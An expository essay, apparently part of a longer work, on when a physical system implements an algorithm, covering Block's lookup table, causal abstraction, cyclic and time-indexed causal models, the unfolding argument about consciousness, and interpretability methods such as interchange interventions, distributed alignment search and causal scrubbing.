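*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes the best-known lookup table in philosophy, a list of conversations that a machine uses to take the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For a one-hour test, programmers list every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine repeats the procedure with the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

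McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that John McCarthy mentioned the idea in 1956. McDermott adds that the trick works only if the test has a fixed time limit, and that the table would be too big to imagine. The table would also have to store pauses, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice a machine that answered both at the same speed.

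Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every situation, actual or possible, and only one of them be intelligent. He accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds work differently from ours.

A similar objection applies to theories of implementation. If a device ran an algorithm whenever it gave the right output for every input, a table of 1,000 sums would run both the left-first and the right-first algorithm. Asking what the device would have done with other inputs doesn't help, because the table gives the right output for all of them. Interventionists usually answer that the table has no S. The algorithm implies that the output would be 12 if S were 9, but the table contains nothing we could set to 9.

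McDermott rejects Block's verdict. He argues that the table might be an optimised version of an intelligent program, produced by automatic program transformations, and that we should then credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the original. Even if he is right, the table may not implement the original's algorithm. A compiler that merges two steps into one can remove a variable, and computing every answer in advance can remove all of them. Whoever filled in the table may well have added x to y, but a causal model of the finished table doesn't include that addition.

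### An address with three cells

To check whether the table has no S, we need a low-level model of it. Suppose it copies the inputs into three address cells, x′, y′ and z′, and outputs the entry stored at that address. For example, the entry at address 123 is 6.

We match the algorithm's inputs and output with those of the table. We match S with the group containing x′ and y′, and take the value of S to be x′ + y′. We put the remaining variable, z′, in the group we ignore.

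With the inputs 1, 2, 3, S is normally 3. To set it to 9, we put 4 in x′ and 5 in y′. The third cell still contains 3, so the table outputs the contents of entry 453, which is 12. The left-first algorithm also outputs 12 when S is set to 9. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and it doesn't matter which we use, since entries 903, 813 and the rest also contain 12. In general, if we put *a* in x′ and *b* in y′, the table outputs *a* + *b* + z, as the algorithm does when S is set to *a* + *b*. The left-first algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the table.

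Geiger, Harding and Icard permit interventions only on whole groups of low-level variables that correspond to high-level variables. This excludes changing z′ alone, which might otherwise be a counterexample because it would change the output even though nothing in the algorithm had changed. We could also avoid the problem by adding a variable to the algorithm that copies z.

The same table also implements the right-first algorithm. We match W with y′ and z′ and ignore x′. Putting 4 and 5 in those two cells selects entry 145, which is 10, as predicted. But the table doesn't implement a single algorithm that contains both S and W, because y′ would have to be in both of their groups.

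This table does have address cells we can set, but they only copy the inputs, so putting 4 and 5 in the first two cells has the same effect on the output as feeding in 4 and 5. Every experiment inside the table repeats an experiment on its inputs, and we learn nothing from it that we didn't already know from the 1,000 outputs.

A lookup table still can't implement some algorithms. Suppose a table adds four digits, x, y, z and w, and the algorithm computes S = x + y, then R = S + z, then R + w. Setting S to a new value should change R, but the table's address cells have no effect on one another, so no grouping of cells matches the algorithm.

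A lookup table can also fail to implement an algorithm that uses an input twice. One of the earlier circuits computed B1 = XNOR(A1, A2) and then C = XNOR(B1, A2). In a table of its outputs with two address cells, we can set B1 to 0 by putting either (0, 1) or (1, 0) in the cells. When both inputs are 1, setting B1 to 0 in the algorithm makes C 0, but the table's entries at those two addresses are 0 and 1. Backtracking gave the same two answers for this circuit, because changing the address amounts to changing the inputs.

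### A single address

Now suppose the low-level model has one address variable, A, which runs from 000 to 999. Its mechanism is A = 100x + 10y + z. A is the only variable between the inputs and the output, so we have to read S from A, as the sum of its first two digits.

This works on normal runs but fails when we intervene. Setting A fixes its last digit, so z no longer affects the output. If we set A to 453, the output is 12, and if we set it to 457, the output is 16. Both count as setting S to 9, but with S set to 9 and the inputs 1, 2, 3, the algorithm outputs only 12. The total cholesterol model had the same fault, since it merged interventions that had different effects.

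A partial map that covers only addresses ending in 3 would exclude 457, but it also fails, because S would have no value on an ordinary run in which z is 7. So the left-first algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of this model, and the right-first one fails in the same way. The table does still implement an algorithm whose only inner variable is the total of all three digits, because addresses with the same total have the same entry. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial.

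An address on a chip is a set of wires, so treating it as indivisible may seem artificial, but whether dividing it helps depends on how the address is encoded. In ordinary binary, an address from 0 to 999 takes ten bits, with 123 written as 0001111011 and 453 as 0111000101. Any group of bits that determines x + y must include at least nine of the ten, and those nine also determine everything about z except whether it is odd or even. A chip that stored the same sums and gave the same answers, but used four bits for each decimal digit, would have a separate group of bits for each digit and would pass.

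### Translating the address

Abstraction-under-translation lets us redescribe A before we look for groups. The obvious redescription replaces A with its three decimal digits. This is one-to-one, because each sequence of three digits gives a different address. The first digit copies x, the second copies y and the third copies z. The resulting model is the same as the model of the table with three cells, so both algorithms pass again.

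To set S to 9 on the original table, we now let A's mechanism produce 123, replace the first two digits with 4 and 5, and keep the last. The address becomes 453 and the output is 12. This changes A's mechanism to 450 + z rather than holding A constant. If z were 7, the address would be 457 and the output 16, which is what the algorithm gives when S is 9 and z is 7. To set W to 9, we change the mechanism to 100x + 45, which gives address 145 and output 10.

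These operations are interventionals. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues showed that setting single digits of a number works like setting separate variables, and these operations are modular for the same reason.

Besides recovering missing cells, translation also works for the table for C = XNOR(B1, A2), which failed even with two separate cells. We redescribe the two cells as the second cell and the XNOR of both, which represents B1. When both inputs are 1, we can now set B1 to 0 while keeping the second cell at 1. This makes the first cell 0, so the table outputs 0, as the algorithm requires.

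### How much of the adding may the map do?

Whether the table counted as implementing the algorithm changed when we split the address into parts, and again when we let the map compute more. Even in the three-cell model, no part of the table adds x to y. The map does the addition, by computing S as x′ + y′. With a single address, the map also has to extract the digits.

Suppose somebody shuffles the table at random, so that the inputs 1, 2, 3 now lead to entry 718 and the inputs 4, 5, 3 lead to entry 026. The outputs stay the same. If the definition permits every translation, one of them undoes the shuffle, and the table still counts as implementing the algorithm. But that translation needs a list of 1,000 addresses, which makes it a lookup table itself. If the definition permits only a translation into decimal digits, the shuffled table doesn't count as implementing the algorithm.

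Banning maps that add would exclude some machines that plainly compute sums. Many fast multipliers use carry-save adders, which keep an intermediate sum as two numbers that are added only at the end. Engineers read the pair as one sum, using the same map that we used for x′ and y′. The adder has already partly combined its inputs, whereas the address cells haven't combined theirs at all, but constructive abstraction doesn't measure how much of the computation is left to the map.

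The definition can still distinguish between tables with different internal structures. McDermott notes that Block's list could be a tree, in which each remark by the judge selects a branch. We can store the sums in the same way, with x selecting one of ten branches, y one of ten further branches, and z the entry. The point the machine reaches after two digits depends on x and y but not z, so we can match it with S. If we move the machine to the point for 4 and 5 before it reads z = 3, it outputs 12. But no point in the tree depends on y and z without also depending on x. So without translation, the tree implements the left-first algorithm but not the right-first one. The same is true of a memory chip that uses x and y to select a row and z to select a column.

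Calling a device a lookup table doesn't settle which algorithms it implements. We also have to say how it finds its entries, which of its parts the model includes and which maps we allow.

### Kanai and Ma's two structures

Kanai and Ma approach the problem by asking when two internal states of a system count as the same. In earlier work, they counted two states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of further inputs. They now call the result a boundary structure, because it depends only on what crosses the system's boundary.

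After two digits, the tree of sums can be at any of 100 points. The point for 1 and 2 and the point for 3 and 0 lead to the same output whatever the third digit is, so they count as one state. Grouping the points this way leaves 19 states, one for each sum from 0 to 18. A machine that keeps a running total in a register has the same 19 states after two digits, so the two machines have the same boundary structure. Kanai and Ma accept that boundary structures don't distinguish a table from a mechanism with the same behaviour, and think that a theory of consciousness needs something that does.

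Their replacement, the mechanism-enriched structure, adds interventions on internal parts and measurements of those parts, called "readouts". Two states now count as the same only if every admissible readout would come out the same under every admissible intervention. If we can read which point the tree has reached, the point for 1 and 2 is a different state from the point for 3 and 0. The tree then has 100 states and the adding machine has 19, so the two no longer match.

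In Kanai and Ma's example, a table that stores the outputs of a small recurrent circuit fails to implement the circuit's algorithm because setting one of the circuit's variables has no lawful counterpart in the table. They accept that a table could implement the algorithm if its physical organisation supported the right interventions and readouts, but say that it would then no longer be a mere table.

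Whether the two machines match depends mostly on which readouts are admissible. If the admissible readouts include the exact point the tree has reached, the tree differs from the adding machine. If they include only the sum of the two digits at that point, and we treat all ways of setting that sum as one intervention, the machines match again. Kanai and Ma want the system's own organisation to determine what is admissible. But grouping the tree's points by sum meets Kanai and Ma's demand for real distinctions, because points with the same sum respond alike when z arrives.

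More than one level of detail meets that demand, as with voltages, bits and bytes, and Kanai and Ma leave open how to choose between them. *From Maps to Metabolism* objects that somebody must still decide which causal profiles are the right ones. That seems correct for the tree. Physics determines what the tree would do from each of its 100 points, but not whether we should compare the adding machine with those points or with the 19 groups they form.

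## How are loops, memory and time put into a causal model?

Most programs change the same memory cells again and again, and many repeat a block of instructions until a condition holds. The causal models we have used so far can't represent this directly, because each has a fixed list of variables, each variable takes one value per run, and no variable depends on itself.

A small machine from Kanai and Ma illustrates the problem. It has two one-bit registers, x and y. At each clock tick, it receives an input bit, u, and updates both registers at once. The new x is the old y, and the new y is the old x XOR u, which is 1 when the old x and u differ. The output is x.

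If we treat these updates as ordinary mechanisms, we get x = y and y = x XOR u, so each register depends on the other. When u is 1, these equations have no solution, because x and y would have to be both equal and different. But the machine still runs on this input. If both registers start at 0, it outputs 0, 0, 1, 1 and then repeats that sequence.

### A copy of each variable for every step

The usual remedy is to use a separate variable for each step, as with the register that held a game's score and then its lives. The mechanisms become x₁ = y₀ and y₁ = x₀ XOR u₀, then x₂ = y₁ and y₂ = x₁ XOR u₁, and so on. Every variable now depends only on the step before, so the loop is gone. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume acyclic models in their account of implementation, and note that it sometimes makes sense to "unravel" a cyclic system through time in this way.

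A finite number of copies is enough if we know how long the machine will run. But a Turing machine can use as much tape as it needs and may never halt, so its model needs infinitely many variables, one for each cell at each step. Ibeling and Icard assign each variable in such a model a whole number as its time and let its mechanism depend only on variables with earlier times. We can then work out the values in order, and there is exactly one solution. A variable may depend on any number of earlier ones, which helps when nobody knows in advance how many objects a program will handle. Their example is a program that reasons about blips on a radar screen, which any number of aircraft might have produced.

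An infinite causal model can be acyclic and still have more than one solution. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, give the equations X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃ and so on forever. No variable depends on itself, but the variables could all be 0 or all be 1, because the chain has no starting point. A model of a program's run avoids this problem because the run has a first step.

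A program that never halts also fits the format, because every cell still has a value at every step. The run has no final result, so a partial map can leave that result undefined. However, we can't always find out what the model implies. Ibeling and Icard proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether holding certain cells fixed would lead it to halt with a given result.

### Equations that must hold together

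*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) keeps the loop and treats the equations as conditions that all the values must satisfy together. One way to build such a model is to describe only the equilibrium states of a system that changes over time, meaning the states in which it no longer changes.

A cyclic model may have no solution or several, and an intervention can change how many it has. In the two-register machine with u at 0, the equations are x = y and y = x, so both registers could be 0 or both could be 1. Setting u to 1 leaves no solution. If we also hold y at 1, x must be 1, so there is exactly one solution. Bongers and colleagues therefore define a model separately from its solutions, so an intervention always produces a model, even if nothing satisfies its equations.

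The loop X = aY + c, Y = bX + d is harmless if ab ≠ 1, because the equations then have exactly one solution. If ab = 1, they have either none or infinitely many. Bongers and colleagues also work out when we can treat the part of a model that contains a loop as a black box without changing how interventions affect the rest. Roughly, that part must have a unique output for every input it could receive.

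A common kind of memory cell is a ring of two inverters, each of which outputs the opposite of its input. The cell can store a bit because its equations, P = NOT Q and Q = NOT P, have two solutions. The last value written to the cell determines which solution it is in, and this dependence on the past is what makes it a memory. The cyclic model leaves out this dependence, so it doesn't determine the cell's state. A time-indexed model includes it as the cell's value at the previous step.

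Cyclic models also complicate the test for abstraction, which compares the results of running two models under an intervention. If we compare their sets of solutions, the models match automatically whenever neither has a solution. Two machines that never settle would then match under that intervention, however differently they behaved.

### Continuous time

The voltages in a chip change continuously, and physicists describe them with differential equations, which give a quantity's rate of change at each moment. Such an equation is hard to turn into a mechanism that computes each voltage from the previous one, because there is always another moment between any two, so no moment comes immediately before another.

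We could choose a short time step and ignore what happens between steps. Suppose a wire starts at 0 V and charges towards 5 V, and its voltage rises at a rate, in volts per nanosecond, equal to the remaining gap. After one nanosecond the true voltage is about 3.16 V. Computing it in one step gives 5 V, two steps give 3.75 V, and ten give about 3.26 V. Peters and Halpern object that a modeler has to devise step-by-step equations for every new system, choose the step and check that the results don't depend on it. They would rather keep these questions about numerical methods out of causal modeling.

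Their own solution is to drop the mechanisms. A generalized model lists the possible outcomes for each set of background conditions and each permitted intervention, and requires only that a variable set by an intervention has the value it was set to. For a differential equation, the outcomes are its solutions. The model no longer has a graph showing which variables depend directly on which. Exact transformation could still apply, since its equation involves only the results of running the models. Abstraction-under-translation would need more work, because a translation builds the mechanisms of the new variables out of the old ones.

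### Many physical steps for one computational step

Hardware often needs several steps to carry out one step of an algorithm. If a processor takes four ticks for every instruction, we can match the algorithm's state after three instructions with the processor's state after twelve ticks, and ignore the variables for the ticks in between.

This doesn't work when the number of ticks varies. A processor that multiplies by repeated addition might take three ticks for 3 × 4 and seven for 7 × 4, so we can't find the product by always looking at the same tick. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues deal with a similar case, bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Their model has a variable for each position in the list after each pass, with infinitely many positions and passes so that the list can have any length.

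The sorting program turns the list 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3 after one pass and 1, 2, 3 after two, and further passes do not change it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remove the passes from the model by first merging all the later copies of each position into one variable whose value is a whole history. For the first position, this history is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The histories of different positions depend on one another, so the merged model contains loops, although the original had none. They then replace each history with the value it settles on. The resulting model sorts any list in one step, however many passes the program needed.

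This model can't represent interventions partway through a run. If we change the 2 to a 5 after the first pass, the list becomes 5, 1, 3 and the program ends with 1, 3, 5, which is not a sorted version of the input. That doesn't count against the abstraction, because we changed one member of a group and constructive abstraction permits interventions only on whole groups. But it means the coarse model doesn't describe how the program sorts, so any other correct sorting program would fit it equally well.

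### Setting a register once and holding it fixed

Once time is in the model, "set y to 1" can mean setting the register at one moment and letting the machine overwrite it afterwards, or holding it at 1 throughout. Icard's interventions on programs are sustained, since they block every later write to the cell. In the table, the two-register machine starts with both registers at 0, and u stays at 0.

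| Step | x and y, no intervention | x and y, with y set to 1 at step 0 only | x and y, with y held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Outputs | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The two interventions also differ in whether later changes in the input u can affect the output. They can after we set y once, but not while we hold y fixed, because u reaches x only through y.

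Kanai and Ma compare this machine with an unfolded circuit that has separate parts for x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁ and so on. The parts for each step feed the parts for the next, and nothing feeds back. The circuit gives the same outputs as the original for any sequence of inputs up to the circuit's length, but Kanai and Ma say the two have different internal structures. In the original, one component represents y at every step, so we can hold y fixed by clamping that component, whereas in the unfolded circuit we would have to clamp y₀, y₁, y₂ and y₃ together.

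They are right about the hardware, but this difference doesn't appear in the time-indexed causal models. Over four steps, the original machine and the unfolded circuit both have the variables x₀ to x₃ and y₀ to y₃, with the same mechanisms. In either model, we set y once by setting y₀, and hold it by setting all four copies of y. Every intervention on these variables has the same effect in both, so any algorithm that is an abstraction of one is an abstraction of the other. Kanai and Ma's list of permitted interventions includes setting x or y at a particular time, which the unfolded circuit also allows.

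The two circuits can be distinguished only if we allow the intervention that holds this one component fixed but rule out the matching intervention on several parts of the unfolded circuit at once. No single part of the unfolded circuit produces the outputs 0, 1, 1, 1 when clamped at 1.

An engineer would have a reason to permit holding the register fixed. A register can break and stick at 1, which would corrupt y at every step, while a broken part in the unfolded circuit would directly corrupt y at only one step. We can represent this by adding a variable for each component's condition, which could be "working", "stuck at 0" or "stuck at 1". In the original machine, one such variable affects every copy of y, but in the unfolded circuit each copy has its own. The two low-level models now differ, and holding the register fixed is an ordinary intervention on a single variable. So Kanai and Ma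 have found a real physical difference, but an algorithm defined only in terms of x, y and u at each step abstracts away from it. They leave open whether a persistent component matters for consciousness.

A circuit with parts for four steps can't carry out a fifth, so only the original machine implements the algorithm with no limit on the number of steps.

### The unfolding argument

Some theories of consciousness treat feedback as essential. Recurrent processing theory holds that what we see becomes conscious when later stages of visual processing send activity back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory assigns each system a number, φ, based on how its parts affect one another, and φ is always zero in a feedforward system, which has no feedback. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, call these causal structure theories and argue that they are either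 false or outside science. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on people's reports, such as pressing a button to say that they saw an arrow.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. Experiments based on reports can't distinguish two systems with the same input-output function.
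4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to explain.

Two robots could behave identically even if one has feedback and the other doesn't. Any experiment that supports a causal structure theory when we run it on the first robot will count against the theory when we run it on the second. The theory's defenders can reply that the second robot's reports are mistaken, but then no experiment could show that the theory is right. Stimulating the brain directly wouldn't help, because Doerig and colleagues count electrodes and magnetic pulses as further inputs.

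The argument needs only a feedforward system with the same outputs as the original, whatever its internal structure. That system could be an unfolded circuit that preserves every step or something closer to a lookup table. The argument is therefore a problem for any theory on which two systems with the same input-output function can differ in consciousness. This includes theories about feedback and theories that tie consciousness to the algorithm a system implements.

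Integrated information theorists accept the second premise. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* grants that a feedforward system could reproduce the behaviour of any discrete recurrent system, and concludes that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that this undermines the theory's foundations, because the theory takes its axioms from reports of experience, and we can't trust those reports if consciousness makes no difference to anything measurable.

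Kanai and Ma answer that unfolding preserves only what happens at a system's boundary, and that their theory also uses interventions inside the system. Their reply shows that two systems with the same behaviour can differ in structure, which Doerig and colleagues never denied, but it doesn't show how an experiment could reveal which structure is conscious. To show that, a defender would do better to reject the fourth premise and argue that evidence about brain mechanisms can support one theory over another, as evidence about mechanisms does elsewhere in science.

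Other critics question what unfolding preserves or whether it is feasible:

- *When philosophical nuance matters* notes that both theories allow consciousness in non-biological systems with the right abstract network structure. They may therefore count as functionalist, and the dispute may partly be about how finely to describe a system's functions.
- *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unfolding a network the size of a brain, even for a few hundred milliseconds, might take "supra-astronomical resources". This seems too pessimistic if we can divide time into steps. With steps of one millisecond, unfolding 300 milliseconds takes about 300 copies of the network. The same work adds that unfolded systems tend to diverge from the originals when somebody intervenes on them, but for the two-register machine this depends on which interventions we compare.
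- *Time consciousness* places discrete time at the centre of the controversy. The argument compares systems that take an input at one moment and give an output at a later one. A system that changes continuously has no steps to lay out side by side, so anyone who wants to unfold it step by step must first choose a time step and show that the approximation loses nothing important.

### Loops through generated text

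Language models combine a feedforward network with a loop. The network produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Activity passes only from lower layers to higher ones, even when a layer uses results computed for earlier tokens. The software then adds the new token to the text and runs the network again, so the top layer's output can affect the bottom layer on the next run.

We can describe the whole process with a time-indexed model that has a variable for each unit at each position in the text. If a network has 80 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, a chain of causes can pass through as many as 80,000 layers, compared with 80 for a single token. But each time the chain goes from the top layer back to the bottom, it passes through a single token, which can carry at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The software also usually picks each token at random,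 using probabilities from the network, so the causal model needs a variable for each random draw.

Suppose a language model simulates the two-register machine by writing down x and y after every tick. If it uses this text as its memory, then changing the digit for y from 0 to 1 after one tick should make it continue from the new value. If it continues as if y were still 0, it must be tracking the registers some other way, perhaps by recomputing them from the inputs each time.

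To hold y at 1, we would have to change the digit every time the model wrote it. Changing a weight is also a sustained intervention, because the network uses the same weights for every token, much as the original machine uses one register for every step. Overwriting an activation at one position is closer to setting the register once.

It is unclear whether a loop through text would satisfy recurrent processing theory, which is about activity returning to neurons that have just responded to a stimulus. The loop would have no special weight under integrated information theory, because that theory applies to the physical chip.

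## How do researchers test whether a trained network implements an algorithm?

Because a trained network's weights aren't chosen by hand, researchers don't know in advance which of its units, if any, hold a variable such as B1. They have to propose an algorithm, guess where the network stores the algorithm's variables, and test the guess. Their main tool is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which sets part of a network to the value it would have had on a different input.

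### Swapping values between two runs

A test has six steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model and pick one of its inner variables.
2. Pick a site in the network that might hold this variable, such as a group of units in one layer.
3. Pick two inputs, called the base and the source.
4. Run the network on the source and record the values at the site. Then run it on the base, but overwrite the site with the recorded values.
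5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs match.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with many pairs of inputs. The share of matches is the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA).

We can try this on the XNOR circuit and the hand-built network with thirteen variables. The variable is B1 and the site is H1 and H2. The base input is 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source input is 1, 0, 0, 0.

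| | Base run | Source run | Base run with B1 from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 in the circuit | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| C in the circuit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H1 and H2 in the network | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| H3 and H4 in the network | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Y in the network | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The circuit predicts C = 0. The network outputs 0.01, which we read as C = 0, so the swap succeeds. We didn't have to decide beforehand which activations mean "B1 = 0", because we took some from the source run.

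One correct prediction is weak evidence that the network implements a circuit. The rewired circuit, which compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, also predicts 0 for this swap when its first inner gate is matched with H1 and H2. But if the source is 0, 1, 0, 0, the rewired circuit predicts 1, because A1 equals A3 in the source, while the network again outputs 0.01. Over all 256 pairs of base and source, the original circuit has an IIA of 100% and the rewired one has 50%.

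In this task, an IIA of 50% is only the baseline, because a site with no effect on the output would score the same. Every swap at such a site would leave the base's output unchanged, which is the right answer whenever the base and the source have the same value of B1, as they do in half of the pairs. IIA also depends on which pairs are used. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note, if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

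### Learning where to look

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a rotation of a layer's activations that puts a high-level variable in a few of the new coordinates. This rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function used to locate high-level variables in the activations.

DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation. For each training pair, it rotates the activations from the base and source runs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and finishes the base run. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the output that the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, adjusts the rotation to reduce this loss, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates.

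Because DAS trains the rotation to make swaps succeed, success on the training pairs is weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm. A rotation of 16 units has 120 adjustable numbers, and a rotation of 768 units has 294,528, so the rotation may fit chance features of the training pairs. A proper test requires freezing the rotation and measuring IIA on new pairs, preferably made from new inputs.

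DAS is how Geiger, Wu and colleagues found the rotation for the matching task, which they call hierarchical equality. They gave each object a random vector and trained small networks with three layers until they solved the task perfectly, even for vectors they had never seen. They then compared three algorithms that all solve the task. One has a variable for whether each pair matches, another has such a variable only for the first pair, and the last just stores the first object and leaves all the work to the final step. These are the IIAs for the first hidden layer:

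| The algorithm's inner variables | Search over groups of units | Group of units closest to the DAS result | DAS, across six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Which object comes first | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.49 to 0.52 |

DAS did much better than either method that used whole units, but only for the two algorithms that compare objects, so it didn't make every hypothesis look good. The figures have two weaknesses: they are the best of three runs, and they come from the pairs that DAS trained on. The search over units tried only blocks of neighbouring units, so it found nothing above 0.60 and missed a group of units that scored 0.73.

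As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS couldn't raise the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Some of its successes in very wide layers may therefore be spurious.

### Has the network computed the variable yet?

A perfect IIA can also mislead, as it did with the lookup table, where the address cells only held copies of x and y and the map did the adding. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked their networks for the same problem. They trained a second rotation within the coordinates that held "the first pair matches", to look for a part that held the first object by itself. The second rotation's IIA was about 0.50, so they found no sign that the network was merely storing the objects there, and it seemed to have compared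 them already.

The result was different for BERT, an older language model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi". If the sentences contain a negation, the answer reverses. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation. DAS found both variables in BERT's ninth layer, with an IIA of 1.00.

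But this time the second rotation succeeded, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. The apparent entailment variable was actually a pair of words, and the network could still compute the relation between them later. Both experiments produced a perfect score for the proposed algorithm, but only the first gave good evidence that the network had computed the variable by that point. IIA alone doesn't show this difference, which matters to someone who wants to know how a network solves a task.

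### Larger models and a common benchmark

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on the task of saying whether a price lies within a given range. It compared four algorithms. One has two yes-or-no variables, for whether the price is high enough and whether it is low enough. Another computes how far the price is from the middle of the range and compares that with half the range's width.

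These two algorithms always give the same answer to ordinary questions, but their answers can differ after a swap. Suppose the base is "Is $2 between $3 and $8?" and the source is "Is $9 between $4 and $6?" The answer to both is no. If we copy "the price is high enough" from the source to the base, the first algorithm answers yes, because $2 is also low enough. If we instead copy the price's distance from the middle of the range, which is 4 in the source, the second algorithm still answers no, because 4 is more than 2.5, half the width of the base's range. The study concluded that Alpaca used the two yes-or-no variables.

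A model this large has too many possible sites for researchers to test each number of coordinates separately. The study therefore used Boundless DAS, which gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy. The method learns these weights along with the rotation.

Methods were hard to compare because different teams tested them on different tasks and models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has four tasks and five language models. In one of its two tracks, researchers submit a site in the model and a way of redescribing its activations, and the benchmark tests whether swapping activations there changes the model's output as a given algorithm predicts. DAS did best in this track, while features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a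 few features from a large learned dictionary, did no better than raw units.

This comparison is somewhat lopsided, because DAS is trained on the outputs that the algorithm predicts and sparse autoencoders are trained without them. Still, sparse autoencoders are supposed to find meaningful features, and their features were no easier to match with an algorithm's variables than single units were, which counts against them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a competition that used the same benchmark. However, more flexible maps also make it easier to fit an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

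### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether the output changes in the right way. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead works out which changes should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, makes as many of them as possible at once, and checks whether the network still performs as well.

For the input 1, 0, 0, 0 to the matching network, B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and the output is 0. If H1 and H2 matter only because they carry B1, we can take their values from any other input with B1 = 0, such as 0, 1, 1, 1. We can also take H3 and H4 from any input with B2 = 1, such as 1, 1, 0, 0. Y is still 0.01, so the output is unchanged. If we test the rewired circuit instead, we can take H1 and H2 from any input in which A1 and A3 differ, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, and H3 and H4 from any input in which A2 equals A4, such as 0, 0, 0, 0. Y is then 0, so the output changes and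 the hypothesis fails.

The full procedure works backwards from the output and makes a random replacement of this kind at every step. It also feeds random inputs into every part of the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Redwood Research used it on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One hypothesis was that a particular component checks whether a closing parenthesis ever comes too early. If so, we should be able to replace the component's output with its output on any other string with the same result on that check.

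An interchange intervention changes only the site and leaves the rest of the network running on the base input, so it may not reveal that some other component also matters. Causal scrubbing randomises those other components, but a vague hypothesis can pass it easily. Under the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters, nothing can be replaced, so the network's performance can't fall. The score therefore means little unless we know how much we could replace under the hypothesis. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the score.

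Redwood Research also says that scrubbing tests a fairly weak claim and won't rule out every wrong hypothesis. Scrubbing checks whether a component treats two inputs alike whenever the proposed variable has the same value for both. The hypothesis doesn't have to say how to translate an activation into a value of that variable.

Each method also makes an assumption about where the network stores variables. A search over units assumes that each variable has its own units. DAS assumes that a rotation can separate the variables within the layer the researcher chose. This assumption can also fail. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol in the direction of an activation pattern and the symbol's position in the pattern's size, and no rotation can separate the two. Causal scrubbing assumes that variables are at the nodes of the researcher's diagram of the network's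 computation. The researcher may redraw the diagram, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, but the method doesn't search for a good one.

### What does an accuracy below 100% show?

If the algorithm were an exact abstraction of the network at the chosen site, every swap would succeed, so a single genuine failure refutes the exact claim. The algorithm may still be an approximate abstraction. If a mismatch counts as an error of 1 and a match as 0, the average error is 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

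Reading 94% as "nearly right" is risky, as the earlier network for AND shows. Suppose we ignore the rotation in its hidden layer and match V1, the copy of the first input, with the unit H1. The swap then succeeds for fifteen of the sixteen pairs of base and source, so the IIA is about 94%. It fails only for the earlier counterexample, with base 0, 1 and source 1, 1. A device that always answered "false" would score 75% on the same pairs.

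All sixteen swaps succeed with the right rotation, so in this case the algorithm was right and the site was wrong. In other cases, the site may be fine but the algorithm wrong, or the network may make mistakes on the task. The same score can also come from an algorithm that fails occasionally on all kinds of input, or from one that works perfectly for some inputs and badly for the rest.

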